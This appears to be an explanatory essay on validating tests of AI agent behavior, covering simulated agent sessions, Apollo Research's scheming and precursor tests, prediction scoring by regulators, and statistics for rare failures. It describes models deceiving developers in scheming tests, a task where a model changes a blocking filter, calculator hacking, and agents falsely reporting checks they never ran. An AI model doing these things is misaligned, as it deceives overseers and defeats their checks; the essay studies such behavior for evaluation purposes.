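An agent's behavior depends on the files, websites and people it deals with. *Behavioral Systems Require Behavioral Tests* (Cherep, Singh and Maes, 2026) therefore argues that researchers should test the agent and its environment as one unit, and record how the agent reaches a result as well as whether it does.

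In one of their examples, two customer service agents both earn a "satisfied" rating within five minutes. The first asks questions and solves the problem, while the second immediately offers a full refund. In their notation, M(A) = M(B) but φ(A) ≠ φ(B), where M is the score and φ is the property we care about. We therefore can't determine the property from the score, however many complaints the agents handle.

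Checking a test against early behavior can miss problems that develop later. Suppose a test predicts the refund agent's ratings perfectly for its first two weeks. Customers may then learn that complaining gets them refunds and file many false complaints, which neither the test nor the two-week check predicted. Cherep and colleagues propose changing the environment on purpose, for instance by making complaints harder, to see whether the agent adapts. Their main examples are invented, but they also describe an experiment that altered prices, ratings and other details on shopping websites. AI agents reacted to all of these changes far more strongly than people do.

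An agent's work is much harder to replay than a chat. An untested agent with access to live systems could do the damage the test is meant to predict. For about 120,000 coding tasks from its own staff, OpenAI had another model simulate the results of the agent's actions. The simulator could consult the original session, the code as it stood at the time, past results of similar actions, and outside services through read-only connections.

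A model tested the simulation's realism by trying to pick the real session from a pair. It mistook the simulated session for the real one 11.6 percent of the time without the extra information and 49.5 percent of the time with all of it, which is close to chance. Sessions that look real could still lead to different behavior, so OpenAI also replayed GPT-5.4's sessions with GPT-5.4 itself and found rates of misbehavior similar to the real ones. This is good evidence that the simulation is faithful, but its ability to forecast a new agent's behavior has to be checked separately.

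### When the criterion is another test

Many researchers can't observe models in deployment, so they check one test against another. Apollo Research did this in July 2025 with two sets of its tests for scheming. It had built the earlier set, which it called precursors, in May 2024 as an early warning. These tests measured whether a model could reason about itself and keep track of what others know, two skills it would need to scheme. In one, the model has to write an email containing a word that a filter blocks, so it must notice the filter and change it. In another, it plans a party to reveal a baby's sex without letting the parent find out beforehand.

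In the later scheming tests, a model with an assigned goal finds information showing that its developers want something else, and it can deceive them or work against them. All the tests had easy, medium and hard versions, with fewer hints in the harder ones. Apollo ran 22 models 100 times on each.

The easy precursors helped somewhat to predict scheming scores, but the hard ones were useless or misleading. Apollo also looked for an alarm rule, such as "until a model reaches 0.3 on the precursors, it won't exceed 0.1 on the scheming tests." Many such rules missed models that schemed. Those that held were often trivial because they ruled out only extremely high scheming scores.

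Apollo offers two explanations. The first is that the hard precursors usually depended on a single unexpected insight, such as suspecting that something was altering the model's own output. Even very capable models often missed it and scored zero, so the scores hardly distinguished between models. The second is that the scheming tests partly measured what a model tends to do, while the precursors measured what it can do.

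The correlations with general capability fit the second explanation. They were .82 for the precursors and .41 for the scheming tests, though the .41 was not statistically significant with so few models. If capability were all the two sets of tests shared, their scores would correlate at about .82 × .41 = .34, and the precursors would account for only 11 percent of the variance in scheming scores. Apollo recommends testing for the dangerous ability itself wherever possible.

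Close agreement between two tests wouldn't prove that they predict serious misbehavior either. Sheahan and Carroll ranked 11 models from several companies by how often an AI judge found any fault in their replies to WildChat messages. The ranking correlated at .97 with one from Petri, an Anthropic tool that invents long conversations to provoke serious misbehavior. The correlation might mean that behavior in ordinary chats predicts behavior when the stakes are high. But Sheahan and Carroll also suggest a more cautious reading, in which common faults such as made-up facts largely determine both rankings. Neither ranking would then reveal much about rare and serious acts.

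### Scoring the people who make the predictions

*Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*, Chan's essay for the research organization GovAI, proposes testing developers as well as their models. A developer submits its test results to a regulator. The regulator prepares new tests of the same general kind, describes them, and asks the developer to predict, without running them, whether the model will pass each one. The regulator then runs the tests and scores the predictions. A developer that predicts badly probably doesn't understand how its results carry over to new situations, and the regulator could demand more testing or delay the release.

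In Chan's example, a developer that gets about half of the yes-or-no questions right has done no better than chance. Chance is too easy a standard if most answers are the same. When a model passes 90 of 100 tests, someone who always answers "yes" will be right 90 times. A better standard, which Chan also suggests, is the score of a control group that knows only basic facts about the model, such as its size.

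The regulator also has to decide whether to penalize underestimates of danger more heavily than overestimates. Underestimates can do more harm, but if they carry a heavier penalty, developers will learn to exaggerate. Chan suggests grading the reasoning behind the predictions too.

Chan raises the stronger objection that a regulator with money for new tests could simply run them, and that if the model passes, it may matter little that the developer failed to predict this. But nobody can run every test, and a developer's predictions on the tests the regulator does run are evidence about the developer's judgment on the tests the regulator can't run. These are still predictions about tests, so a developer could predict test results well and be wrong about real use.

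### No failures in 300 runs

Suppose a model goes through 300 independent test runs without a failure. The highest failure rate that remains plausible is the one at which so clean a record would occur only 5 percent of the time:

(1 − p)^300 = .05, so p = 1 − .05^(1/300) = .0099

The model could therefore fail in about 1 percent of uses, which is 10,000 failures in a million. The real rate may be far lower, or even zero, but the test can't show that. When the number of clean runs, n, is large, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n, so a tester would need about three million clean runs to bring the limit down to one failure in a million uses.

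The calculation assumes that the runs are independent and that the grader catches every failure. If the 300 runs were ten repeats of each of 30 scenarios, and the model always did the same thing in a given scenario, there would be only 30 independent observations. The upper limit on the failure rate would then be 9.5 percent. If the grader catches only half of the failures, the limit doubles. The limit also applies only to situations like the ones tested.

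OpenAI's simulations have the same problem at a larger scale. OpenAI doesn't expect them to measure behavior that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A disaster that happens once in ten million conversations would have about a 10 percent chance of appearing in a simulation of one million conversations.

The search for new kinds of misbehavior has an even higher threshold, because the audit is unlikely to recognize a pattern from a single case. For GPT-5.4, the researchers assumed that the audit would find anything that appeared at least ten times in 700,000 real conversations. A behavior that occurs in 0.003 percent of conversations would appear about 20 times on average, and fewer than ten times in only one of 200 such samples. The audit found nothing new, so if the assumption is right, a new misbehavior above that rate is unlikely. The main support for the assumption is that the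 audit, run in hindsight on simulated conversations, would have caught calculator hacking before GPT-5.1's release.

Testers can measure rare failures with fewer tests by concentrating on risky situations and then correcting for how common those situations are. Suppose an agent has permission to delete customers' files in one of every 1,000 tasks. If it completes 3,000 such tasks without a wrongful deletion, its rate of wrongful deletion is probably below one in 1,000 for those tasks, and so below one in a million over all tasks. Ordinary sampling would have taken three million tasks to show this. But the method works only if the tester knows which situations make the failure possible.

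### Designing a validation study

Suppose a company wants to know how often its next coding agent will say it ran a check that it never ran. A sound study would take five steps.

1. **Name the criterion.** The company could count false reports per 100,000 completed tasks during the second and third weeks after release. Software logs show whether a check ran, so the count needn't depend on the AI grader that scored the test.
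2. **Preregister the prediction.** The company publishes a rate, a margin of error and a scoring rule before the release, much as Benjamin and colleagues registered their predictions about the marshmallow children's midlife finances. If it later improves the method, it keeps the old forecast on record.
3. **Sample realistic contexts.** The new agent repeats a random selection of recent tasks with simulated tools. If the true rate is 50 per 100,000, then 20,000 tasks will produce about ten false reports, with a typical chance error of 32 percent. With 200,000 tasks, the error falls to 10 percent.
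4. **Compare with a simple baseline.** The forecast should beat the current agent's real rate. If the company wants to rank several agents, the test should also beat a general capability score, since capability is a likely confounder.
5. **Repeat the study for each new model.** One accurate forecast may be luck. A record of many would show how large the errors usually are and whether they lean in one direction.

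Even a long record of forecasts will have a gap, because companies try not to release the models that look worst. If a forecast is alarming, the company will probably retrain the model, and nobody will find out whether the forecast was right. The published record will then consist mostly of models that looked safe, so it will be weak evidence about how well the method recognizes a dangerous one.

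Companies can partly fill this gap by checking forecasts against their own staff's use of a model, which often starts before the public release. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on forecasting misbehavior from simulated internal coding work. But staff are a small and unusual group of users, and if a model is too dangerous to give to them, there will be no real rate of misbehavior to compare with the forecast.
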